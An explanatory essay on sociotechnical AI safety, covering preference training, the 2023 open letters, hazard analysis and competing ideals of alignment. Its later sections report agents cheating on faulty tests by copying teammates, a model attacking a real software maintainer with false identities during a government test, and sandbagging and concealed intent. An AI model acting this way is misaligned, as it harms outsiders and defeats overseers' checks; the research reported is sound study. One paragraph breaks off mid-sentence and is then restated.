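# Sociotechnical AI Safety: How Alignment Research Bears on Bias, Disinformation and Economic Disruption

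## Background: alignment research, AI ethics and where the dispute began

Sociotechnical AI safety is the view that an AI system's safety depends on the people, institutions, rules, markets and incentives around it as well as on the model itself. Air travel is a sociotechnical system in this sense, because its safety depends on pilots, mechanics, airline schedules and regulators as much as on the aircraft. Supporters of the view conclude that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, cannot go well without the study of social harms such as discrimination, deception and lost work. The view became prominent in 2023, when two groups of researchers who had worked mostly apart argued in public over which dangers of AI deserve attention.

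### How developers train and deploy a language model

Much of that argument concerned large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose varying strengths are called "weights". The model's rules come from training, not from engineers writing them by hand. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a training algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake, and that over many adjustments the network picks up patterns in its data.

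In the first stage of training, a language model processes an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, and learns to predict each next fragment from the ones before it. At this stage it can continue almost any passage plausibly, but it has not been specifically trained to answer questions helpfully or to refuse to help with a crime. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls everything that comes after this stage "post-training".

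An important part of post-training is preference training, which adjusts a model towards outputs that human raters, or a model standing in for them, judge better. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps. First, the developer collects judgments: a rater sees a question and two candidate answers, and picks one. Second, the developer trains a separate "reward model" to give every answer a numerical score that fits those picks. The usual statistical assumption, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out, is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

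$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of one point gives A about a 73 per cent chance. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. Third, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of the answers that score well.

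The score is a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what people want. It can only reflect what the raters noticed and cared about, so it depends heavily on who they are and what instructions they had. In *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, a report on a November 2023 meeting at Stanford, Valenzuela and Harding (2024) warn that unrepresentative raters could make a model less useful to under-represented groups. At the same meeting, Lambert listed assumptions built into the method, including that people's preferences stay the same over time and across contexts. Outsiders can rarely check how much these assumptions matter, because companies keep most reward models private. A variant called constitutional AI replaces the human raters with a language model that ranks answers against a written list of principles. The rankings then depend on the judgment of whoever writes the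 list, at first researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models.

Once the model is trained, a company may deploy it as a chatbot, which answers messages, or as an agent, which can also run programs, browse the web or carry out a long task with little supervision. Bengio and colleagues consider agents riskier because a person has less chance to step in before a mistake does damage.

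### Kinds of harm, and the fields that study them

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what it is meant to pursue. Researchers disagree about who decides what that is and about what they are aligning. AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems, though some people use the term only for work on catastrophic harm. AI ethics is the research tradition concerned with fairness, accountability and transparency in AI systems already in use.

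Present harms, often called near-term harms, come from systems now in use. For example, the news organisation ProPublica reported in "Machine Bias" on racial inequalities in the use of risk-scoring software in American pretrial detention, where a poor score can help keep a person in jail before any conviction.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of a whole society or beyond, from misuse of AI or loss of control over it. One example is an epidemic started by someone who could not have made the pathogen without a model's help. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help of this kind.

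Existential risk is a narrower category, covering human extinction and a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The standard example is a permanent loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or switch off a population of AI systems. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for such a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, including autonomous operation. The three kinds of harm therefore have different types of evidence. Researchers can document present harms case by case, while arguments about extinction have to rest on theory, laboratory tests and extrapolation.

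### Two research traditions

AI safety grew out of worries about machines far more capable than people. The best-known statement of these worries is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In a much-repeated thought experiment, a machine with the single goal of making paperclips consumes everything people value to make more of them. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021), a comparative history of several AI subfields, identifies extinction as the danger around which AI safety organised itself. The field's characteristic work was forecasting what AI would be able to do and pursuing "value alignment", which means matching a machine's programmed objective to what the relevant humans want.

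Researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley brought the subject closer to ordinary engineering with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). They argued that accidents can be discussed without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it could make the discussion needlessly speculative. They defined an accident as a case in which a designer had an objective in mind but the system built for it produced harmful, unexpected results. They set out five research problems, illustrated with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

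| Problem | Where the trouble starts | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The formal objective leaves out things that matter | Knock over a vase because that way of cleaning is faster |
| Reward hacking | The formal objective has a loophole | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the true objective is too expensive to do often | Throw away a stray phone because it cannot ask about every object |
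| Safe exploration | The robot learns by trial and error | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | Use office habits on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues wrote that they strongly supported work on privacy, fairness, economics and policy, but they set it aside as a different class of problem. Their discussion of side effects nevertheless overlaps with economics. They observed that avoiding side effects is a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities, the economic term for costs that fall on people outside a transaction. The concept applies to a company's choices as readily as to a robot's.

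Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, later took three of the five problems and looked for a real failure to match each. For safe exploration they chose the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software did not identify a pedestrian who was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers had the means to review how operators behaved but rarely used them, and American accident investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". The case shows that a company can have a safety mechanism and get no protection from it, though better software might still have saved the woman's life, and a handful of chosen cases cannot show how common such failures are.

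The AI ethics tradition began with systems already used to sort people. Andrus and colleagues trace it to older work on bias in computer systems, data-mining researchers' concerns about bias in the 2000s, and the attention that ProPublica's investigation and arguments from discrimination law later drew to the issue. Its technical branch developed mathematical definitions of fairness. Some require similar treatment for similar individuals, while others require equal acceptance or error rates across groups. Some of these definitions are incompatible, so choosing among them is a moral judgment about which bias matters most.

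A series of workshops on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning grew into a conference, called ACM FAccT since 2020, which first met at New York University in February 2018. The organizers expected more than 450 people from computer science, law, the social sciences and policy. One of the conference's first awards went to a study of software that helped staff at a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania decide which reports to pursue.

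The two traditions had always had some contact. Three weeks earlier, in New Orleans, the first conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) had included both in its programme. The conference guide (AAAI/ACM, 2018) lists a session on value alignment on the Friday morning, followed directly by one on bias and fairness. The opening public panel was on superhuman intelligence, and the organisers announced that it would also cover bias, regulation and the displacement of workers. Two organisations concerned with existential risk were among the sponsors. Even so, Andrus and colleagues found three years later that the fields overlapped in substance but had little exchange with each other.

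### The open letters of 2023

The success of ChatGPT, released in November 2022, brought both traditions to the attention of politicians and the press. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda, automate away all jobs, or eventually outnumber and replace people. They wanted auditing, liability for harm, labels for synthetic media and institutions able to cope with economic disruption. The first work they cited was a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", in which AI ethics researchers criticized large language models.

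Those researchers objected at once. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, one of the four listed on the paper, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". On 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: exploited workers and mass theft of data, a surge of synthetic media, and power concentrated in few hands. They also argued that language about "powerful digital minds" shifts responsibility from the builders to the product. They wanted laws requiring companies to document their training data and answer for their systems' outputs, and a say for the people most affected, such as content moderators, gig workers and artists. Their objections rested on the distraction argument, which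 critics of AI safety have made ever since: that talk of existential risk draws attention and resources away from present harms.

The charge is partly accurate, since the pause letter does not mention the labour of data workers or the taking of artists' work. It goes too far on synthetic media, because the signatories raised concerns about propaganda and asked for watermarking, which Gebru and colleagues also endorsed. The deeper disagreement was over whether the danger came from the growing power of the systems, as the signatories held, or from the conduct of the companies, as their critics argued.

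A second statement, announced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), followed on 30 May. Its single sentence ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the number of signatories at more than 350. They included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, the first-named author of the 2016 paper. The organisers deliberately kept the text short. In the preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes in part, they wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The sentence did not mention present harms, though the press release called it crucial to address those too.

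In June the ACM FAccT conference answered with its own statement, which pointed to biased algorithms that deny people life-saving healthcare and to language models that worsen manipulation. It urged policymakers to use the tools researchers already had for auditing and resisting such systems. More than 250 members of the FAccT community eventually signed. The camps were less uniform than the exchange of letters suggested, as the signatories included Gebru but also Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a prominent alignment researcher at MIT. VentureBeat reported that another signatory, Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, cited a working group's view that present harms and uncertain future ones both called for urgent attention.

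### "AI safety on whose terms?"

The following month, Nelson and Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University and a member of FAccT's executive committee, argued for that position in the journal *Science*. Their essay, *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023), claimed that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI. Governments and companies were setting research priorities at the time. Britain had put £100 million into a new taskforce on AI models, and large companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products.

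Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) summarizes their argument that the technical agenda could not settle what accountability companies owe or how to govern a technology that may transform society, and that safety work had to include the values of many different groups. Lazar also argued at the Stanford workshop, as Valenzuela and Harding record, that "safety" is itself a normative goal. To set it well, researchers need deep technical knowledge and an equally good understanding of how technology interacts with incentives and power.

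Aaron Snoswell, an AI researcher writing in The Conversation that same July, argued more bluntly that alignment is poorly defined, that AI safety involves more than software, and that treating it as a technical problem hands technologists decisions that belong to democratic institutions. He allowed that alignment research might still be useful. Unlike Gebru and colleagues, Lazar and Nelson did not dismiss future dangers as imaginary, and held that the same sociotechnical approach is necessary for those dangers too. This claim is more ambitious and harder to establish. A better model clearly will not fix unjust bail decisions by itself, but it is less obvious that keeping control of a very capable machine requires knowledge of institutions, as Lazar and Nelson commit themselves to saying when they use the word "only".

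The disagreement has outlasted the letters. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a 2025 response to the first *International AI Safety Report*, grants that preference training may make a model more reliable but denies that anyone can *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025)

That last paragraph went wrong mid-sentence. This replaces it and completes the section:

The disagreement has continued since the letters. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first *International AI Safety Report*, accepts that preference training may make a model more reliable but argues that it cannot justify calling a system safe. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from disasters in aviation, nuclear power and finance. Meanwhile, Bengio and colleagues limited the second *International AI Safety Report* to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left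 out bias, which the first report had covered, saying that other bodies assess it.

The case for that division of labour depends on whether researchers can separate work on alignment from work on social harm, or whether the two share causes and remedies. The letters of 2023 never settled this. If researchers cannot separate them, the next question is what collaboration would require of engineers, social scientists and the people whom AI systems affect. Gebru and colleagues also charged that attention to catastrophe crowds out work on present harms. That charge is partly factual, because it depends on whether such attention measurably reduces the attention, money, staff or law devoted to those harms.

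## Is safety a property of the model or of the system around it?

Supporters of the sociotechnical view argue that testing a model is not enough to establish that an AI system is safe, so a laboratory cannot leave the study of hospitals, markets and laws to other people. Their reasons come from a tradition decades older than today's AI systems.

### From coal mines to AI systems

The idea of a sociotechnical system comes from a study of British coal mining. In 1951 Eric Trist, of the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, published *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*. Under the older method, pairs or small groups of men worked a short stretch of coal, did every job from cutting to loading and set their own pace. Machinery made it possible to work one long face, and managers divided the labour among about forty men on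 three shifts. One shift cut into the coal, the next moved the conveyor and extended the tunnels, and the last loaded the coal. Each shift depended on the one before, but men on different shifts hardly met and had separate pay agreements. Trist and Bamforth described low output, absence and shifts that constantly blamed each other, and traced these problems to the poor fit between the equipment and the way managers had organised the work around it.

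Later Tavistock research in the Durham coalfield gave stronger evidence that the machinery did not determine the result. Some crews there used longwall equipment but shared the jobs and the pay, and they produced more coal and missed fewer shifts than crews with the conventional division of labour.

A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organisations, rules and incentives through which it has its effects. The definition requires the social and technical parts to shape each other, which is more than people simply using the technology. The same machine can therefore give good results in one organisation and bad ones in another.

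Researchers turned this work into principles for designing workplaces, and Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, revised eight of them for AI. One is that people should be able to see how a task is going and why. Herrmann says colleagues who know the system should help explain its behaviour, rather than leaving this entirely to an explanation feature in the software. Another is that teams should be free to decide whether and when to use AI for a task.

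*Unsafe at any AUC* applies the idea to safety. (AUC, "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model tells two kinds of case apart.) The paper defines an AI system to include the data, model, user interface and logs, as well as review procedures, purchasing, staff incentives and economic pressures. It calls safety "emergent", meaning that safety arises from interactions among the parts and is hard to describe one part at a time. Boeing, for example, argued to regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX-8 airliner had already performed well in a military tanker. But the airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody had explained to the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

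A definition this broad is hard to use. Nobody can inspect everything from training data to political economy before a launch, so an analyst has to leave things out, and some omissions are worse than others.

### Five abstraction errors

Computer scientists call this omission "abstraction". They describe a problem by its inputs and outputs and ignore the rest. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), by Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and three co-authors, describes five "traps" that researchers fall into when they treat a social problem this way. The risk scores that American courts use before trial can illustrate all five.

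The framing trap is to examine too small a part of the system. A developer may measure how accurately a score predicts rearrest, but judges decide whom to jail, and they may follow the score for some defendants and override it for others. The portability trap is to move a tool into a setting it does not suit. A score fitted to one county's arrest records may mislead judges in a county where the police patrol differently. The formalism trap is to replace a disputed idea with a formula. Equal error rates across racial groups capture one meaning of fairness, but a defendant may also think it unfair to have no way to challenge the score.

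The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a tool changes the people around it. Judges who see a rearrest score in every case may come to treat prediction as the main purpose of the hearing. The solutionism trap is assuming the best remedy is technical. A court might reduce missed hearings more by sending reminders or paying bus fares than by predicting who will stay away.

Selbst et al. described errors of reasoning in fairness research but did not measure how often those errors cause harm. Most of the errors apply to safety with little change, because a tested model and a model in use can differ in all these ways. Formalism is a partial exception because people disagree about whether equal error rates are fair, but hardly anyone disputes that a patient who dies from taking the wrong medicine has been harmed.

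### Testing a medical chatbot at three levels

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind offered a way to avoid the framing trap. They proposed evaluating an AI system at three levels: its capabilities, its interaction with people, and its impact on wider systems such as the economy. Suppose a hospital gives its patients a chatbot. A patient types in symptoms, the chatbot drafts advice to rest at home, see a doctor or go to the emergency department, and a nurse approves the draft before the patient sees it.

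At the level of capability, testers examine the model's output. They can give the model written cases with known diagnoses, ask it about drug interactions, and compare its errors across patients of different ages or languages. Such tests are cheap and easy to repeat, and a bad result is a good reason to stop. But they don't show what happens when the model deals with a real patient, who may be worried and forget to mention taking a blood thinner.

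A language model can perform much better alone than people do when using it. Andrew Bean and colleagues, in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where they should seek help. Models tested alone on the same scenarios named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using those models did so in less than 34.5 per cent, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked. The models' own scores did not reveal this problem. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

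*Unsafe at any AUC* describes how, when a medical chatbot recommends a harmful medicine, the nurse who failed to catch the mistake is blamed. An evaluation of human interaction would have to include the nurse as well as the patients. People who only supervise an automatic process tend to become complacent and lose track of what it is doing, as the paper notes in discussing the Uber crash.

Even a good trial with patients and nurses misses effects on people outside it and effects that appear only after it ends. The hospital might close its telephone advice line once the chatbot is running, which would hurt patients who cannot use a chatbot. Nurses who mostly approve drafts might lose practice at assessing patients themselves. If hundreds of hospitals buy the same model, they will all be exposed to the same errors, whereas different nurses would have made different mistakes.

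An evaluation of systemic impact would look for such effects by tracking waiting times, late diagnoses, staffing and access to care across a whole region. But these figures come late and have many causes. A rise in late diagnoses might be due to the chatbot, a staff shortage or a bad winter, and regional statistics cannot show which piece of advice went wrong. Weidinger and colleagues found that most existing safety evaluations tested only capability, so developers knew least about the levels at which patients would feel the effects.

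### Tracing hazards before they cause harm

All three levels rely on measuring results, whereas System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working out what could go wrong before there are any. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed it with John Thomas from an accident model she had proposed in the early 2000s. Older methods looked for a component that might break. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains that Leveson's model instead attributes most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems to unsafe interactions and inadequate control.

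*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three AI systems: a model in the Netherlands that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a learning algorithm in Canada that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use to plan videos. The same steps work for the hospital chatbot.

The analyst begins with losses, which are violations of something a stakeholder values. For the chatbot, these include a patient's death or injury, the exposure of private conversations and damage to the nurse's professional reputation. The analyst then identifies hazards, which are system conditions that could lead to a loss, such as a patient acting on unsuitable advice or waiting at home during an emergency. The analyst also marks the boundary within which somebody has some control. Rismani and colleagues give the example of a construction firm that can put up safety fences on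 the roof it is repairing but not on the house next door. Similarly, the hospital can restrict what the chatbot recommends, but it cannot make patients describe their symptoms accurately.

The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs whom and what information comes back. Managers choose the supplier and set the nurse's workload. The developer updates the model, the nurse approves or rejects its drafts, and the approved advice guides the patient. Complaints, rejected drafts and news of patients' recovery should pass back up the structure. These roles can shift. In the sepsis case, Rismani and colleagues noted that a system designed to advise physicians partly controls them once they are required to use it.

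With the diagram complete, the analyst takes each control action and asks how it could create a hazard. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist of six possibilities. The last step is to find loss scenarios, the circumstances that could bring an unsafe control action about. For the hypothetical hospital, the results might include these:

| Check | Unsafe control action | Loss scenario |
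|---|---|---|
| Absent | The nurse does not pass an emergency to a doctor | The screen lists drafts by time of arrival, with the urgent one at the bottom |
| Incorrect | The chatbot recommends a painkiller that reacts with the patient's blood thinner | The chatbot has no access to prescription records |
| Mistimed | The nurse approves "go to hospital now" three hours late | Managers planned staffing for an average day |
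| Wrong sequence | The developer updates the model before the hospital tests the new version | The contract does not require notice of updates |
| Prolonged | Managers keep the service open after the night nurse leaves | They do not know that unread drafts then go out automatically |
| Stopped early | The chatbot ends its questions before asking about pregnancy | The developer shortened conversations because users rated long ones badly |

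Each scenario suggests a safety requirement, such as a contract that obliges the developer to announce updates. Better model training might fix the missing question about pregnancy, but it would not fix the staffing plan.

The method works only for losses that somebody can list in advance, so it misses any harm that nobody has imagined. Everyone agrees that an aeroplane should not crash, but Rismani and colleagues point out that people often dispute the harms of AI, which also vary with the setting. Their list for the image generators included loss of creativity and loss of diversity, and an artist and a software company may well disagree about whether either has occurred.

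STPA also requires somebody with enough control to meet the safety requirements. Developers choose a model's data and design, but Rismani and colleagues found that developers have little control over what the model learns. For a general-purpose product, "use of the product" is too vague a boundary to identify which hazards are controllable, so the researchers drew their boundaries around particular uses. They also added a type of loss scenario that conventional STPA does not usually consider, in which updates, retraining or new uses outpace the safeguards. Their three cases show that an analyst can apply STPA to AI, but not that doing so prevents accidents.

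Cost is another obstacle, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* treats it as the main one. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* reports that language models can help by working through the checklist. But the analyst then depends on another AI tool whose mistakes affect safety.

### "AI safety is not a model property"

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stated the sociotechnical position in the title of their 2024 essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*. One of their main examples is the phishing email, which tricks people into opening a harmful link or attachment. A criminal can ask a model for an ordinary business message and add the link afterwards. The model cannot tell the criminal from a marketing department, and it would be useless if it refused both. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model,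 for instance in email software that checks links.

This is convincing when the harm depends on facts the model cannot see. It is less obviously right about harm that no user intends, as in two cases from 2026.

#### Agents that cheat in company

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on cheating with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code to suit the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents cheated by making their code return the wrong answer that the test expected, when they could honestly have failed the test or reported it.

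Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code teammates had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 4 per cent when it contained only honest work. The model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

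Other changes to the agents' surroundings also affected how often they cheated. Agents working alone, with no cheat to copy, cheated in 30 of 68 cases after being told in one sentence that code passing the visible tests counted as accepted. A line reporting that an audit had reversed an acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. A warning from an honest agent worked fairly well when the record carried no verdict on the cheat, with 20 per cent of agents cheating, but 82 per cent still cheated when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. Catching the cheats was only a partial remedy. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats in the record still cheated.

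Testing GPT-5.6 Luna only on its own would have badly underestimated its cheating in a team, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. Both models had the same surroundings, so the surroundings cannot explain the difference. Vaid suggests that alignment training may be part of the reason, but warns that the ranking of models may depend on the setting. In another 2026 study, an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results do not show how often such outbreaks of cheating start in ordinary use.

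#### An attack during a government test

The other case occurred in July 2026 during a routine exercise at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Staff set AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, they ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of the runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious run, the model tried to insert malicious code into a real, publicly used software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

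The set-up explains much of what happened. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Staff had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and a mistake in some runs made the task appear impossible within its intended limits. The institute had no monitoring designed to follow the runs as they happened, and the last safeguard was a careful stranger. UK AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities grew. This is the loss scenario that Rismani and colleagues added to STPA.

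The models nevertheless behaved differently in the same exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute followed this up in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which tested eight models in 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 in none.

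Järviniemi and colleagues also recreated the original run in simulation and added information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person. It stopped in 22 of 25 replays once they also added an explicit instruction not to attack. The set-up gave Mythos 5 the opportunity to attack, but the replays are strong evidence that the model itself tends to press on with its task, even when it has better information about the situation.

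The low scores are harder to interpret than the high ones. The newer Claude models often suspected they were in an alignment test, so they might behave worse when they don't suspect a test. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles as its reason for holding back, which suggests it might attack if those obstacles were smaller.

Narayanan and Kapoor's title is therefore too strong if taken literally. Models differ in ways that affect how likely harm is in the same surroundings, and training can presumably change those differences. Both cases are still consistent with a narrower claim, that no property of a model is enough to make every system containing it safe.

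### What an examination of the model can settle

Testing a model alone can show what it does in situations the tester supplies, such as whether it knows which medicines react badly together, how often it refuses dangerous requests and whether it attacks outsiders when its task gets difficult. It can even show how readily a model follows bad examples, which is part of Vaid's result. In many of the experiments Vaid wrote the teammates' record in advance, so no real team was needed. But testing the model doesn't reveal which situations are worth trying. Someone first had to look at workplaces and notice that companies now run agents in teams that read one another's work.

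Of the findings about a model, evidence that it lacks an ability applies most reliably across settings. If a model cannot help to design a pathogen even when experts with good tools try to make it, it will not do so in a school, a hospital or a criminal's flat. This holds only until someone retrains the model or gives it better tools. Safety also cannot rest on inability when people want the model to have the ability in question, such as writing emails or advising patients.

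Testing the model for those abilities will not answer the questions that matter most to the people affected, such as whether an email's sender is honest, whether a tired nurse catches the wrong prescription, whether patients without a smartphone now wait longer, or whether anyone has the authority to switch the service off. Answering these questions requires evidence from the hospital and the people it serves. The hospital would still need to know about the model, because even excellent nurses would be a poor defence against an agent that behaved on the hospital's network as Mythos 5 did in July.

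## What the words alignment and AI safety cover

Researchers use "alignment" for several different goals, and they disagree about whether "AI safety" covers every harm from AI or only the worst ones. The claim that alignment research depends on the study of social harm may be true by definition or hard to establish, depending on which goal "alignment" refers to.

### Three ideals of alignment

To align something is to bring it into agreement with something else, so anyone who calls an AI system aligned should be able to say what they have aligned and to what. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) sorts the answers in the research literature into three ideals: Task Reliability, Social Judiciousness and Takeover Avoidance.

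Under Task Reliability, a system is aligned if it does what people want it to do, and misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the best possible ones. Developers align measurable behaviour with their own intentions. In this sense, training a chatbot to follow instructions is alignment work, and so is training a vision model to describe photographs accurately. This makes alignment hard to distinguish from ordinary product improvement. Jha and colleagues find this usage in OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper, which called language models "not aligned with their users" because they could produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text.

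Under Social Judiciousness, a system is misaligned if, in the settings where people use it, its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable social trends. Alignment covers the system in use and the social relations around it, and the standard comes from outside the company. A system can fail because its training data are biased, unrepresentative or unreliable, as when a face-recognition data set contains too few darker-skinned people. It can also fail because powerful or malicious people use it for their own ends.

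Under Takeover Avoidance, a system is misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". Jha and colleagues have in mind future systems more capable than people, though the definition, read literally, would also include a bot built to defraud pensioners. The fear is that training could give such a future system a goal its developers never intended, and that the system would have reason to hide the goal until nobody could stop it. The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared in this line of research around 2016, and companies later extended it to their products.

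A system can meet one ideal and fail another:

| System | Meets | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| A recommender that maximises clicks, as its developer intended, and polarises its users | Task Reliability | Social Judiciousness |
| A translation app that garbles restaurant menus | Takeover Avoidance | Task Reliability |
| A hypothetical future assistant that does every job well while concealing a plan to escape human control | Task Reliability, as far as anyone can measure | Takeover Avoidance |

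Jha and colleagues give the example of a recommender that chooses which posts a person sees next. Its developer judges it by the share of suggestions that people click. If angry political posts get the most clicks, a recommender that learns to show them is doing its task well while its users grow more hostile to one another. Whether the system counts as reliable depends on how one describes the developer's intention. If the developer wanted satisfied users, and counted clicks only because satisfaction is hard to measure, the system is also unreliable.

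Under Social Judiciousness, alignment research depends by definition on the study of social harm, because nobody can tell whether a system worsens social trends without studying society. Under Task Reliability, a developer with a clear and harmless task can often manage without social science. Under Takeover Avoidance, it is harder to say whether alignment research needs social science. Lazar and Nelson's position depends on showing that it does, since they held that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI.

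### When the ideals conflict

Jha and colleagues also argue that progress towards one ideal can set back another. They distinguish "harms from incompetence", which occur when a system is bad at its task, from "harms from misdirected competence", which occur when it is good at something that serves a bad end. A predictive policing model that picks up biased associations from its data is an example of the first, and a persuasive chatbot used by a propagandist is an example of the second. Making a model more capable can remedy incompetence, but it makes misdirected competence more dangerous. Takeover is always a danger from misdirected competence, whereas social harm can come from either.

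Their main example is reducing hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Fewer hallucinations mean better answers for users and less misinformation. But a model that is more accurate about facts may also understand its own situation better, including when someone is testing it. If that model had a hidden goal, it could use this knowledge to evade oversight or to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. People worried about takeover might therefore oppose the improvement unless it came with new safeguards.

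Task Reliability can conflict with the other ideals because checking that a model does a set task well is easier than checking that it avoids every way of doing harm. Jha and colleagues point out that a developer may raise a model's scores in mathematics and find that it hallucinates more. They cite OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which hallucinated more often than the company's GPT-4.5. They also cite 2025 OpenAI research showing that training a model to keep objectionable thoughts out of the reasoning it writes before answering may leave the bad behaviour in place and teach the model to hide its intent.

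Jha and colleagues accept that the ideals sometimes support the same measures. For instance, filtering harmful material out of the training data can reduce both social harm and the risk of takeover with little loss of performance. But they argue that even a shared project such as outside testing can go wrong, because an official worried about demographic bias might order a test of whether a model can copy itself without help. They add that anyone who thinks the ideals are broadly complementary needs to argue for it, and that they have found no such argument in the published literature.

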